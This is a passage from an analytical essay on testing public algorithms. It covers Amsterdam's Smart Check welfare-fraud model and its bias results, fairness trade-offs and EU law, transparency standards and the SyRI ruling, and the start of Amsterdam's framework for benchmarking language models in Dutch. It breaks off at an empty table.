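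Before using the model on live applications, the city tested it on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results were poor by the city's own measure. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western nationality. The Pulitzer Center adds that men were 14 percent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

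The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Overall, though, Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

The city then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, so that some files counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 files from Western applicants, 40 of them labeled investigation-worthy, and 100 from non-Western applicants, 60 of them labeled that way. A model trained on these files will tend to treat anything that correlates with a non-Western nationality as a warning sign. If each investigation-worthy Western file counts as 1.25 files, and each of the other Western files as 0.83, the Western group has the equivalent of 50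 files of each kind. Swapping the two weights does the same for the non-Western group. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so features that correlate with nationality are less useful to the model.

Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern. On the test data, they made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

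But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the difference grew after the reweighting. The city had not tested for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. A tester cannot easily rule this out by checking every combination of characteristics, because the groups quickly become too small. Five characteristics with two values each make 32 combinations, so 1,600 applications would leave an average of 50 in each.

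### The pilot and its end

Smart Check went live in 2023 and processed nearly 1,600 applications. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was barely better than the old process at picking applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned in a new form. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

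Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the model's training data, in which more than half of the files were worth investigating. This made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose half of the training files were worth investigating and a score of 0.56 meant a 56 percent chance that a file was. If only 7 percent of live applications were worth investigating, and the features were equally informative about them, the same score would mean a chance of about 9 percent. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the inflated scores would not explain why the bias had changed direction.

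Some of that change could have been due to chance. The Pulitzer Center gives the total number of applications but not the number in each group. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 49 of 800 women and 40 of 800 men, the women's risk would be 22 percent higher than the men's. But the 95 percent interval for the ratio would run from about 0.82 to 1.84, so the model might have been more likely to wrongly flag men.

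The city's final evaluation fits this reading. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the evaluation could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect. The platform reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts Lighthouse Reports. The accounts also disagree about whether that comparison was possible. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, while Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application at the same time.

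Sources disagree on when the pilot ran and when the city ended the project. The pilot ran between June and August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, between April and August according to openresearch.amsterdam, and between April and July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced he was stopping it, and the city council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says instead that the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024.

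The city stopped because it could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. No pilot of 1,600 applications could have provided that certainty, so the model was bound to fail this condition. A more useful condition would have stated how large a difference between groups the city would tolerate and how many applications it needed to detect a difference of that size. The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. By then the city had already spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

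### What the impossibility result rules out

It might seem that a better team could have equalised all the measures at once. A mathematical result rules this out in most cases. It rests on an identity from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*

Here *p* is the base rate, *v* is the precision, and *d* is the detection rate, the share of people needing investigation whom the software flags. True positives make up *p* × *d* of the group, and for each of them there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false positives, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones. Multiplying the two gives false positives as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share with nothing to investigate, gives the false positive rate. For Dutch applicants in Amsterdam, the detection rate was 44 percent,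 and the identity gives 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 0.26. For non-Dutch applicants, with a detection rate of 59 percent, it gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.44.

For a given precision and detection rate, a group's false positive rate rises with its base rate. So when two groups have different base rates, no system can have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate for both, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

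Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, conflicts with the false positive rate in a simpler way. The share equals the rate multiplied by 1 − *p*, so if base rates differ, the two measures cannot both be equal across groups unless there are no false positives. The city therefore had to choose between them.

COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, made this kind of conflict famous. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Yet the tool was calibrated, meaning that among people with the same score, about the same share of each group reoffended. Both findings were correct, and people disagreed about which mattered.

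The mathematics prevents all the gaps from reaching zero together, but they can all shrink. Lighthouse Reports is therefore wrong to write that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition." If the model flagged 30 percent of each group, and wrongly flagged 12 percent of each group, the false positive rate with Amsterdam's base rates would be about 23 percent for Dutch applicants and 30 percent for the others.

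| Measure | Gap in the first model (percentage points) | Gap in this example (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 0 |
| Share wrong among the flagged | 6.3 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.1 |

Three of the four gaps disappear and the fourth shrinks by more than half. The gap in detection rates shrinks too, from 15 points to 8. Amsterdam's reweighting of its data widened the gap in the false discovery rate, but another correction method might have avoided this.

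In this example, however, the model would meet three standards of equality by becoming useless for the non-Dutch group. In that group, 60 percent of flags would be right, but 60 percent of the group needed investigating anyway, so the city could do as well by choosing applications at random. The model would also miss more of the applications that needed attention. A more accurate model would be a better way to narrow the gaps. If it still flagged 30 percent of each group, but wrongly flagged only 9 percent of each group, the false positive rates would be about 17 and 22 percent, and the flags would be informative for both groups. That might take better features or more careful labels, which reweighting does not provide.

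### Why EU law has no formula for discrimination

EU law may not settle which fairness measure a city should use. It forbids direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is objectively justified. To be justified, the rule must serve a legitimate aim and be suitable for achieving it, the harm must be proportionate, and there must be no less intrusive method available.

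According to Weerts, lawyers broadly accept that leaving a protected characteristic out of a model prevents direct discrimination. Some scholars argue, however, that using certain proxies can also count as direct discrimination. Smart Check left out nationality, so its main legal risk was indirect discrimination.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no fixed formula can decide discrimination cases. In their account, the European Court of Justice assesses discrimination in context and often by intuition. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what kind of harm counts, how serious it must be, and which evidence to admit. These are normative choices, and the court has not reduced them to general thresholds. An engineer therefore has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule to build into her software, and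 if she picks a threshold herself, she makes a decision that belongs to a judge.

Weerts shows that choosing a statistic still leaves open which outcome counts as a disadvantage, which characteristics the law protects, which population to compare, and how large a difference calls for action. Amsterdam may have defined disadvantage too narrowly. Weerts writes that being selected for a check by risk profiling is a disadvantage by definition, even if no penalty follows. On that view, a court would look at all the flags. Amsterdam's first model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. Equalising only the wrongful flags would not have removed that disadvantage, though the city could have tried to justify it.

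With thousands of applications in each group, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant. Weerts points out that someone still has to judge whether a difference that small matters.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell nevertheless want courts to have a common starting point, and propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a protected group's share of those who got the bad outcome with its share of those who did not, and does so separately among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose the benefits office flags 170 of 1,400 claims, and is more likely to flag claimants with irregular incomes than those with steady ones.

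| Income | Dutch claims flagged | Non-Dutch claims flagged | Non-Dutch share of flagged claims | Non-Dutch share of unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Irregular | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 100 of 1,000 | 70 of 400 | 41% | 27% |

Overall, non-Dutch claimants make up 41 percent of flagged claimants and 27 percent of unflagged claimants, a disparity of 14 percentage points. Among claimants with the same type of income, there is no disparity. Non-Dutch claimants are flagged more often because they are more likely to have irregular incomes.

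This does not show that the office acted fairly, because someone still has to decide whether an irregular income is a good reason to flag a claimant. If such claimants mostly make mistakes because the form is confusing, the office could rewrite the form, which would be less intrusive than investigating them. Weerts similarly warns that labels based on a poor definition of fraud would count innocent mistakes against people whose first language is not Dutch, who may make more of them. A tester can make almost any disparity disappear by conditioning on enough factors, so she should have to justify each one.

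The choice of condition also connects this measure to the ones Amsterdam considered. If the office compares only claimants who had nothing to investigate, the two nationalities are flagged at equal rates exactly when their false positive rates are equal. The legal question is whether this is the relevant comparison.

The proposal by Wachter and her co-authors is better understood as a standard form of evidence than as a legally aligned fairness standard, which is how Iritie and Lenders (2024) describe it in *From Laws to Algorithms*. A judge can use the figures to see where to look, but still has to decide whether the disadvantage is serious and whether the office can justify it. Weerts likewise concludes that statistics can never replace the legal test.

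Evidence of discrimination can be difficult to collect because data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as sexual orientation and migration background. A public body may therefore be unable to check whether it discriminates against the people the law protects. Weerts suggests that public bodies could sometimes work with Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which is allowed to process such data for research under strict conditions.

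### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan thinks most of this effort is misdirected. An algorithm is only one part of how an organisation makes decisions about people. Officials set goals, staff interpret scores, and the people affected may or may not be able to appeal. He argues that fairness is a property of this whole system, so calling an algorithm fair because of its statistics is a category error.

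When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. A test of the scores alone would have missed this disparity because it came from differences in how judges changed their decisions. Leniency increased more among judges in mostly white rural counties than among judges in racially mixed cities, while Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release.

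Smart Check could have had the same problem. After it flagged an application, an enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation before any home visit. Suppose 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group got a wrongful flag, as the city intended. If officers dismissed 80 percent of these flags for Dutch applicants but only 50 percent for non-Dutch applicants, then 27 Dutch and 69 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000 would face a needless investigation, even though the model met the city's standard for equal treatment.

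Narayanan also argues that comparisons between groups distract from other injustices. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, it would still be questionable to jail people for crimes they have not committed. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether it can predict job performance. One video interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when researchers digitally added a bookshelf behind him, and software like this could be demeaning to all applicants even if it treated every group equally.

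Finally, he holds that choosing a fairness standard is often a political question. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it had chosen by cost, and Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one. He thinks democratic politics should settle how far the company should make up for a history of segregation, and that no scholarly definition can settle it.

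These arguments are convincing against the claim that a good score proves a system is fair, but they are weaker against testing itself. People often call a rule unfair while recognizing that it is only one part of an institution. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of unemployment can be unfair to women on maternity leave, even if staff apply it politely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* takes the term to mean ordinary fairness in the use of algorithms. On that view, a biased model is a defective part of a larger system, and an engineer may reasonably test it before installing it.

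Narayanan accepts some of this. He and his co-authors wrote in an earlier book that fairness measures are "at best diagnostics," which may reveal that the whole system is discriminatory but should never be constraints that a model must satisfy. A diagnostic can still be valuable, as when Amsterdam's first test found a serious bias before the model had affected any applicant.

Narayanan's best examples also rely on measurement. Researchers discovered what had happened in Kentucky by comparing how many defendants judges released, and the benefits office could discover its officers' bias by counting needless investigations as well as wrongful flags, using the same confusion matrix for both. For this reason, some of the professionals Weerts interviewed already want to test the other steps in their procedures. Narayanan's argument is therefore a good reason to measure later in the process, where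 people suffer the consequences, and to test separately for what comparisons between groups cannot show, such as whether the software works and whether an applicant can appeal.

When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but the Pulitzer Center found in 2025 that it had postponed the report several times.

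## Testing for transparency

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. But people who agree on the word may want to find out very different things. When Amsterdam postponed its report on human bias, it kept its residents from learning how well caseworkers treat applicants. A woman whose welfare application the city has just refused would gain little from that report, because she needs to know why the city refused her.

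### Who needs to learn what

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) advises public buyers to specify what a supplier must make explainable, to whom and at what stage. The buyer should also state what the explanation is for, because Winfield and colleagues, while drafting a transparency standard, found it hard to decide what to require without knowing how people would use the information. The table gives a norm and a test for each of four audiences at the benefits office. The office would have to justify the pass marks.

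| Audience and purpose | Norm | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant who wants to contest a refusal | The refusal letter must give every reason and the facts behind each | Compare 100 letters with the decision log, then interview the recipients | No letter omits a reason, and 80 percent of recipients can say what to dispute and how |
| A caseworker deciding whether to act on a flag | She must see which facts raised the score, and where they came from, before she acts | Give her 40 old cases, 20 of them with an error planted in the data | She finds at least 16 of the errors and wrongly rejects at most two of the sound flags |
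| An auditor checking the office's conduct | The office's records must be enough to reproduce any decision | Rerun 100 past decisions chosen at random | All 100 results match |
| A member of the public judging whether the office should use the software | Anyone must be able to find out which systems the office uses and how they performed, within a month of any change | Compare the public register with internal records, then question residents who have read it | The register contains no false or outdated statement, and 80 percent of readers answer correctly |

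An applicant needs to know every reason for a refusal because a true but incomplete explanation can mislead her. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes an applicant who learns only one of three reasons. If she fixes only that problem and applies again, she may get another refusal and lose time and benefits. She could still have passed the office's earlier interview about refusal letters, which required her to name only one condition. Only the decision log would show that the letter had left out two reasons.

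European Union law requires something similar. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an account of how the decision-maker used her data, detailed enough for her to check and contest the result. The United States has no such general right, although lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027. However, *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that policy texts often do not specify whether an explanation should cover the whole system or a single decision, or whether people should receive it before or after the decision.

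Researchers often favour counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, for example "You would have qualified if your income had been €40 lower." This may help someone who accepts the decision and wants to qualify next time. It is less useful to someone whose March wages the office counted twice, because she needs to see the income figure the office used. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that standard explanations can point to errors in a model but do not give sufficient grounds to overturn a decision.

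Applicants whose claims succeed may need explanations too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) points out that the information people are owed does not depend on whether the decision went their way. If the office awards someone €300 a month when she is entitled to €400, she can discover the mistake only by seeing the calculation. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that applicants for food benefits in the United States lacked clear explanations of both decisions and calculations. The office should therefore include approval letters in its sample.

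Explanations can harm caseworkers' judgment. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. The office could show half of its caseworkers the flag with the explanation and the other half only the flag. If those who see the explanation find an average of 11 of the 20 planted errors and the others find 14, the explanation is making caseworkers trust the model too much. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register mentions work instructions and training to prevent this. A document review can confirm that the instructions exist, but testing staff with planted errors would show whether they work.

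Amsterdam might have failed a strict version of the auditor's test. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding error. The conclusions were substantively the same, but an auditor would want to know why the results differed.

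Members of the public often have to request information and wait for it. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, asked the country's ten largest municipalities for the impact assessments of algorithms they used, and eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request. An office could easily measure its own delays, though a quick reply may still contain nothing useful.

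### Checklists, levels and scores

The simplest measure of transparency is whether the office has published the required information. But a yes-or-no check gives the same credit for a vague page as for a thorough one, so some tests use levels instead.

The best-known example is *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, from IEEE, an international association of engineers, which introduces the standard IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield and colleagues describe an earlier draft of the standard, which defined levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each level describes a property, and the tester decides whether the system demonstrably has it. The table summarises the draft's levels for robots.

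| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log also records sensor readings, commands and movements, with times |
| 3 | The robot can answer "Why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
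| 4 | The robot can answer "What would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also receive tools for visualising the log |

A designer can work out what to build next from these levels, but not from a demand for "more transparency". Under the draft, however, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Fraud software with a good manual for caseworkers could therefore comply even if applicants could learn nothing about it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and they want assessors to report the level for each group along with the evidence.

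The standard's groups also suit robots better than benefit decisions. The caseworker is the user of the fraud software, so the applicant it scores would probably count as a member of the general public. The levels for that group first require the system to identify itself as a machine, then add warnings and information about the data it collects. None of this would tell an applicant why the software flagged her. An office that adopts the standard should therefore treat applicants as a separate group.

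Another approach is to count disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that other organisations build products on, against 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

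The average had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the lower score as a decline. It also notes that the researchers changed their indicators in 2025 for the first time, so part of the drop could come from harder questions. The list of companies also changed, but newcomers cannot explain the whole drop, because six companies that also took part in 2024 lost between 2 and 37 points. Companies that stopped answering the same question are better evidence of a real decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024, but not in 2025, how much computing power and energy it used for training.

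Public scoring can also encourage companies to disclose more. For the 2024 edition, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. But in a total score, a point for publishing an organisational chart counts as much as a point for naming the outsiders who evaluated a model's risks. A benefits office choosing a model should read the indicators that matter for its use, then check whether the disclosed information is true.

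### Whether people understand the explanation

A complete and easily available explanation may still mislead its readers. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They trained a small neural network on credit data with six facts about each applicant, and told participants that it assessed requests for a higher credit card limit. The model was 73 percent accurate.

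The researchers first interviewed nine people about three ways of explaining a decision. One showed how much each fact contributed to the applicant's score, another showed what changes would have reversed the decision, and the third used a curve to show how the score would change if one fact changed. Participants generally understood the information each explanation showed. But when the researchers asked about something an explanation did not show, they often made up a plausible answer. For instance, they treated features of the curve as evidence of how important a fact was. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes.

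Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation cannot support their conclusion and offers one that can answer their question. They tested it online with 316 participants, using the explanations based on contributions and curves, and measured how well people understood the information provided and whether they recognised unsupported conclusions. The chatbot improved recognition of unsupported conclusions for both types of explanation. The improvement was statistically significant, but many people may still have been mistaken, and the participants had no real credit at stake. The study still gives the benefits office a good reason to test for false confidence.

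The office could do this by adding a question that applicants cannot answer from its refusal letter. For example, it could ask whether a neighbour with the same income but one more child would qualify. If the letter gives the income limit for only one size of household, the correct answer is that the reader cannot tell. Suppose 50 of the 138 applicants who answered the original three questions correctly say confidently that the neighbour would not qualify. These 50 have understood their own refusals but might discourage someone else from claiming money she is owed.

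Auditors and other professionals can misunderstand explanations too. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for finding bias in hiring algorithms, recruited 35 human resources professionals and 35 job seekers. It measured their objective understanding separately from how well they thought they understood. An office should do the same with its auditors, since an auditor who finds a dashboard clear may still misread it.

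### What the court could not verify about SyRI

In 2020, a Dutch court ruled on a fraud detection system whose workings the government had kept secret. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) linked files from different public bodies to identify people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property and housing. Several civil society organisations and two individuals sued the Dutch state, and a trade union federation joined them.

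The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) recounts the state's argument that SyRI merely compared existing records using a simple decision tree. The state explained that each risk indicator carried a number of points and a total below a threshold would not produce a potential hit. But it did not disclose the risk model or the indicators, because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The court therefore could not verify what kind of system SyRI was, what steps the decision tree contained, or how officials had validated the model.

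The court also could not assess whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on poverty or an immigrant background. Staff checked the results for errors, but the government did not disclose how they made the final selection.

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life for a legitimate purpose, such as protecting the country's economic well-being, if the interference is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some interference. But to find SyRI proportionate, it needed to see what the system did with people's data and what protected people from abuse or arbitrary treatment.

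Secrecy also made it hard for people to protect themselves. The law did not require the government to tell someone that SyRI had processed her data or produced a risk report about her. The report could remain in a register for up to two years. She could ask whether it was there, but she might never suspect that it existed. The court found it difficult to see how she could defend herself. It ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 and had no binding effect.

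The court could not tell whether the government had dealt with the risk of discrimination, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. Besides the secrecy, it objected that the law allowed officials to combine large amounts of data without a comprehensive independent review beforehand. It still left room for some secrecy, because it said the state needed to provide either insight into the risk model or other legal safeguards to compensate. A benefits office could follow this reasoning by letting an independent reviewer inspect any indicator that it keeps from the public.

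### Smart Check in the Algorithm Register

Public registers are meant to prevent this kind of secrecy. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study commissioned by the Dutch interior ministry, explains that openness about algorithms should let citizens, organisations and the media scrutinise the government and check whether it obeys the law. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check is a useful test of whether a register achieves this.

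The entry lists the system's purpose, the sources of its data, the human checks on its advice and a link to its data protection assessment. Of the headings shown, only the begin date is blank. A test of whether information was published would therefore give the entry a high score. It would give credit even for "Technical design," although the text there only repeats the advantages the city expected from the pilot. The entry does not name the type of model or give the score above which the system flagged an application.

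A test for accurate public knowledge would give a much worse result. The entry, which the city last changed on 10 September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use, but the automatic English translation says that the city "is conducting a pilot" from April to July 2023. The entry also still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, selects applications better than staff do, and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations. The table compares the answers a resident would get with what happened.

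| Question | Answer in the entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Does the city still use Smart Check? | It is out of use, but the description presents the pilot as current | The city stopped the pilot in 2023 |
| Did it treat groups more equally than caseworkers? | Yes, on almost all sensitive characteristics | The final evaluation could not determine whether it discriminated |
| Did it reduce unnecessary investigations? | Yes | Accounts of the pilot disagree |
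| Why did the city end the project? | No answer | The city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate |

These claims may have seemed reasonable before the pilot, since the city's tests had gone well. But nobody replaced them after the pilot gave the city reason to doubt them. The date of the last change can make the entry look more reliable than it is. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page shows that the city changed two other out-of-use entries within ten minutes of changing Smart Check's. Someone may have been updating the entries for retired systems one after another without checking their descriptions.

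An ordinary comprehension test would not catch an unsupported claim in the entry. If 80 of 100 residents read the entry and answered that Smart Check treated groups more equally, they would have understood the text correctly but believed a claim that the final evaluation could not support. The tester has to mark their answers against the pilot's evaluation instead of the entry. The draft IEEE standard supports this approach, because Winfield and colleagues define transparency as the transfer of honest information and exclude anything false or deceptive. The city could keep its original claims as a historical record if it dated them and put the evaluation results beside them.

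### Seeing a system and holding it to account

Even an accurate register might change nothing. The ideal of transparency assumes that people who can see how a system works will understand it, and that understanding will let them hold it to account. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that this can fail in several ways. People may see computer code without understanding it, or an organisation may release so much material that nobody finds the important part. A system may also change after people have examined it, and those who discover a problem may lack the power to make anyone fix it. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend examining the people and institutions around an algorithm as well as its inner workings.

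The SyRI case partly supports them. The claimants never saw the risk model but still defeated the legislation, because a court had the power to rule against a government that would not explain itself. In Amsterdam, journalists saw a great deal of Smart Check, but the city had stopped it before they published their investigation.

Disclosure did, however, allow outsiders to discover things the city had not reported. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for similar material in other investigations, but Amsterdam released its code and documents immediately. Over eight months, the journalists ran their own tests on the model and its results, and found that the reweighted model was biased against full-time parents. They also published figures that other people could use to check the city's choice of fairness measure.

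Transparency therefore makes accountability easier without guaranteeing it, and an office should test the two separately. To test accountability, an auditor could follow 50 objections that identified an error and check whether each reached someone with the authority to correct the error, and whether that person did so within six weeks. An office could pass or fail this test whatever the quality of its register.

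### Privacy, security and gaming

The Dutch state had some reason to worry that people would adjust their behaviour. According to the court, the legislative history had already described one suspicious pattern, in which someone with several lock-up garages registers multiple vehicles in a short time. A person hiding assets could avoid matching this pattern by registering the vehicles in a relative's name. An income limit is different, because someone who earns less to stay below it really does have a lower income. Publishing error rates for different groups would do little to help someone cheat. The office can therefore keep a few easily manipulated indicators secret and still publish the legal conditions and the results of its tests.

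The balance also depends on the type of system. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* notes that giving every reason for refusing access to restricted files could help an attacker probe the security policy. For benefit claims, it concludes that the harm to applicants from an incomplete explanation matters more. Winfield and colleagues also recognise a tension between transparency and security, because secrecy is often a first line of defence.

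Explanations can reveal information about other people. A refusal letter might mention a partner's undeclared earnings, which the applicant may not have known about. Statistics can also reveal personal information. If the office reports that it wrongly flagged both applicants of a certain nationality in a small town, their neighbours may be able to identify them. Combining small groups in the statistics would protect their privacy but could hide unfair treatment of one group.

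Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports individual applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied incorrect or fabricated figures, though it saw no sign of this. It suggests that similar arrangements could make it possible to audit other public algorithms. The results would be more trustworthy if an independent body, such as Statistics Netherlands, ran the tests. Journalists still would not receive the records, but they would not have to take the city's word for the results.

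## Testing general-purpose language models for public use

Smart Check did only one job, so Amsterdam could define a wrongful flag and count them. But staff at the benefits office might use a single large language model to simplify a letter, summarise a case file and answer a question about housing benefit, and a norm that suits one of these uses may not suit another. When an applicant asks what she is entitled to, the model should indicate when its answer is uncertain, but the same caution would spoil a training exercise in which it plays an angry applicant so that new caseworkers can practise.

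Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that static benchmarks cannot adequately evaluate general-purpose language models because the models' behaviour depends on context. Even slight rewording can change their answers. In 2022, for example, Google's LaMDA gave different answers to nearly equivalent questions about family that used the words "important," "not important" or "unimportant."

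A public body can first test a general-purpose model for qualities that matter in most uses, and then test it for each use separately. Amsterdam has taken the first of these steps with its "Grip on LLMs" framework (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, *From Values to Benchmarks*, 2026). The framework compares 31 models in Dutch, because good performance in English does not reliably carry over to other languages.

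### How Amsterdam chose its values

The city invited nine of its own experts, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer, to join an advisory board. Seven answered a questionnaire in March 2025. It began with an open question about which values mattered most, so that a ready-made list would not influence the answers. The experts then rated ten values from 1 to 5. Six of the seven gave inclusion the top score, and five gave it to factuality. Cost averaged 3.7, and knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's data came last.

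The full board then discussed what each value meant in practice. Members said they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits. The researchers therefore separated honesty from factuality. Members also said that inclusion meant a model should respond consistently whatever the user's gender, religion or origin. In the final framework, energy use and social bias share first place and factuality is third.

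The researchers also interviewed 18 people across the city organisation with different roles in choosing models. Even technical staff struggled to interpret published benchmark scores. Some said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another worked just as well in practice and did better on other values.

Finally, 429 users of the city's internal chatbot answered similar questions. They rated quality and factuality far above the other values, and inclusion and sustainability much lower than the board had. Samson and colleagues suggest that these users were focused on finishing their tasks and may not have known about the wider risks. The board's make-up could also explain the difference, since it included an inclusion officer and a sustainability officer, and two people can noticeably shift the average of seven people's ratings. The researchers used the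 survey mostly to check that they had missed nothing important, and recommend giving users more weight next time.

All three groups worked for the city. Nobody consulted the residents who would receive the letters and advice, although Dong and colleagues found that people outside a group can misjudge what its members want.

### From inclusion to four bias scores

To test for inclusion, the researchers used two existing Dutch benchmarks. One consists of questions about short scenarios. For example, a scenario might describe a young man and an old man who both tried a new app, followed by the question of who found it difficult. The scenario doesn't include the answer, so a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. Other versions include the answer, to test whether the model still follows the stereotype when the answer contradicts it. The scores for age and disability come from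 this benchmark.

The other benchmark simulates hiring decisions and provides the scores for gender and country of origin. It measures the largest difference between groups in the share of candidates the model favours. If the model favoured 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the gap would be 0.10. The researchers average the gaps from two versions of the prompts, one framed around gender and the other around names.

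Google's Gemma 3 27B had a gender gap of 0.23 in the first version and 0.00 in the second, which average to its reported score of 0.12. An office that saw only this score would not know that the bias depended almost entirely on the prompt's wording. A score of zero can also mislead, because a model that recommended every candidate would have no gap but would be useless for hiring.

The tests also cover less than the board asked for. Members named religion, but none of the four scores measures it. Amsterdam recognises sixteen protected grounds, including nationality, postcode, pregnancy and social class.

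### Honesty and factuality

To test factuality, the researchers used three sets of 100 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, common sense and resistance to plausible falsehoods. No honesty benchmark existed in Dutch, so they built one with 530 prompts. Language models generated candidate prompts from a set of examples, and people checked, selected and corrected them. Each prompt involves one of five limits that a model should acknowledge. The table shows how often four of the models did so.

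| What the prompt involves | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
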